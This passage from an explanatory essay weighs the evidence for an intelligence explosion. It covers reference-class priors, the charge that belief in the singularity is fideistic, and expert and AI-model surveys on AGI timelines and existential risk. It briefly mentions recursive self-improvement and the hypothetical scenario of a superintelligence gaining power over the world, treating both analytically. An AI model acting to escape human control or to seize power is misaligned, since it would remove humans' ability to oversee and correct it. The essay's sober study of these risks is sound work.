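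The prior is low partly because Thorstad includes so much in the hypothesis, from lasting acceleration to machines in control of human destiny. He points out that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, and he says exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. Someone who expected only that slower growth would still predict enormously capable machines by the 2040s, but their claim would be less extraordinary.

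### Choosing a reference class

A defender can also question the prior. We usually base a prior on how often similar things have happened, so it depends on which things we consider similar. Statisticians call this the choice of a reference class.

If the reference class is modern economic growth, an explosion looks very unlikely. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about 150 years, with no lasting acceleration even as electricity, cars and computers spread.

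Over a longer history, economic growth has accelerated greatly twice. By Robin Hanson's rough estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. Two accelerations in about 10,000 years suggest a 2% chance of another per century. If we count doublings of the economy instead of years, the next acceleration would be due this century, because farming lasted about ten doublings and world output has doubled about seven times since 1800. Both calculations rest on two cases, and estimates of ancient output involve a lot of guesswork.

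Failed predictions about AI are a third possible class. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, recorded one success among the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but it did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021 or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

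Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025, which the site also counts as a miss. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). That figure covers only one company, but the prediction seems to have been wrong mainly about the date.

Forecasts of measurable progress, by contrast, have mostly been too slow. Benjamin Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, AI researchers did not expect AI to be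 able to write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

The table applies the same evidence, with a strength of 20, to four priors. The priors of 0.1% and 50% are only stand-ins for "very unlikely" and "about due".

| Reference class | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Modern economic growth | 0.1% | 2% |
| Past accelerations, counted by century | 2% | 29% |
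| Prominent AI predictions | 20% | 83% |
| Past accelerations, counted by doublings | 50% | 95% |

Evidence with a strength of 10,000 would raise even the first row to 91%, but nothing now known about self-improvement is close to that strong, so the choice of class still matters a great deal.

None of these classes is clearly right. The record of AI predictions is better evidence about the people who make them than about machines. Modern growth is a better guide to how new technologies usually affect the economy, but throughout that period people did the research, and nobody could copy a researcher. The dispute is over whether AI that does research and can be copied will break the pattern, so choosing a prior that assumes either answer would be circular. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) notes that the growth law behind the failed population forecast for November 2026 has returned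 as a hypothesis about software. That history is a good reason to distrust the curve, but not enough to reject the hypothesis.

The person making a claim usually has to support it, so someone who says there will be an intelligence explosion has to give reasons. Someone who says the chance is 0.1% is also making a claim, and has to defend a reference class just as someone who says 99% does.

### The charge of faith

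Selmer Bringsjord and Alexander Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, made a harsher criticism in 2012. They considered beliefs about things that are both momentous and unseen, such as God or a coming singularity, and distinguished three views of what such a belief should rest on:

- Rationalism requires a deductive proof or argument. The strong version demands an outright proof, and a moderate version accepts an argument that is "evident".
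- Empiricism requires direct perception of the being or event.
- Fideism recommends believing without evidence, or even against it.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord found no adequate argument for the singularity. They considered the premise that human-level AI will arrive uncertain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. They thought that what we observe counted against the singularity, since a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine. They concluded that believers were relying on faith, which they considered unacceptable in science and engineering.

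Their standards are too strict for beliefs about the future. Nobody can directly perceive a solar eclipse in 2090 or prove from logic alone that it will happen, but astronomers have excellent grounds to expect one because they combine observations with well-tested laws. If an "evident" argument may have premises of that kind, the question is how well tested the premises about AI are.

The comparison with a toddler no longer helps the Bringsjords' case, because leading AI systems now converse fluently. If the gap in 2012 was evidence against human-level AI, its disappearance is evidence for it. There is also more direct evidence now of machines contributing to AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading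 conference. It also notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

The evidence for acceleration is weaker. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour, and Anthropic had announced that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". But agent workdays measure effort rather than discoveries, and Anthropic was describing a possibility, not reporting a result. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already improve their own ability to make further improvements, but that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Nobody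 has observed a superintelligence gaining power over the world, so belief in that step rests entirely on argument and analogy.

Thinking that human-level AI is likely, or giving an intelligence explosion a substantial probability, is therefore not faith, but certainty that an AI god is coming goes far beyond the evidence.

In the historical version of the charge, Geraci and Robinson describe how popular claims by Moravec and Kurzweil borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. This may explain why some people find the claims attractive. But a forecast can resemble a prophecy and still come true, so we can't tell from the resemblance whether the premises are false.

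### Confident disbelief

Some critics are as certain as the believers they attack. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) says there is no evidence for the singularity, and that believing in "even mildly human-like AI" requires considerable delusion. Its argument about AI is that spreadsheets and databases have no minds.

This too is faith by the Bringsjords' standards, because the proposed proofs that machines can't match us all have gaps, and nobody can perceive that something will never happen. The 2018 claim is also less plausible now, since AI that can hold a conversation and solve research-level mathematics problems is at least mildly human-like.

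Justifying a 95% estimate still takes more evidence than justifying a 5% one, because the whole story comes true only if every step succeeds. But a lack of good evidence that it will happen does not show that it will not. That conclusion needs its own evidence, such as a measured limit on self-improvement.

### Expert surveys

People who study AI may know things that outsiders can't easily check, so their forecasts are a kind of testimony. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026, it asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical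 occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

The research project AI Impacts asks researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but that the researchers had answered it in December 2024.

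| Group | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts researchers | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| AI Impacts researchers | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | 2098 |

The first two dates are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would agree by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not to exist leaves out the 20% chance that the panel would not agree before 2100.

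The last two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet researchers put the second milestone 56 years later. They may have imagined different obstacles when they read "task" and "occupation", but AI Impacts doesn't claim to know the full explanation. Whatever the reason, a forecast that shifts by half a century when the wording changes is weak evidence about the date. Also, only 10% of those invited responded, and the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find participants.

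Neither AGI nor high-level machine intelligence is an intelligence explosion. The institute came closer to that topic when it asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans, the top level of Nate Silver's scale, and a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture. The superforecasters gave 8.5% and 23%.

These experts have tended to underestimate recent progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that was only five of 15 problems. Such errors are a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner. They are a weaker reason to raise the probability of an intelligence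 explosion, which also depends on what happens after AGI is reached.

The experts disagree far more about danger than about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. We can't tell from the answers which average to use, and neither describes what either group believed.

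Agreement can be misleading as well. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models probably agree because they learned from the same texts, including earlier surveys, so 241 similar answers provide little more evidence than a few would. Human experts also read one another's work, but they still disagree widely.

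Some of the disagreement is about definitions. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that help create better versions of themselves and can carry on with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 26% said such systems already exist, 35% expected them in three to 25 years, and 3% said they would never exist. The researchers had much the same public evidence, so at least some must have applied the definition differently.

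Because the experts disagree widely, an outsider can't settle the matter by deferring to them. She would first have to decide which of them to believe, which requires looking at their reasons for accepting or rejecting each premise. Their disagreement doesn't mean that the right probability is 50%, or that every answer is equally good.
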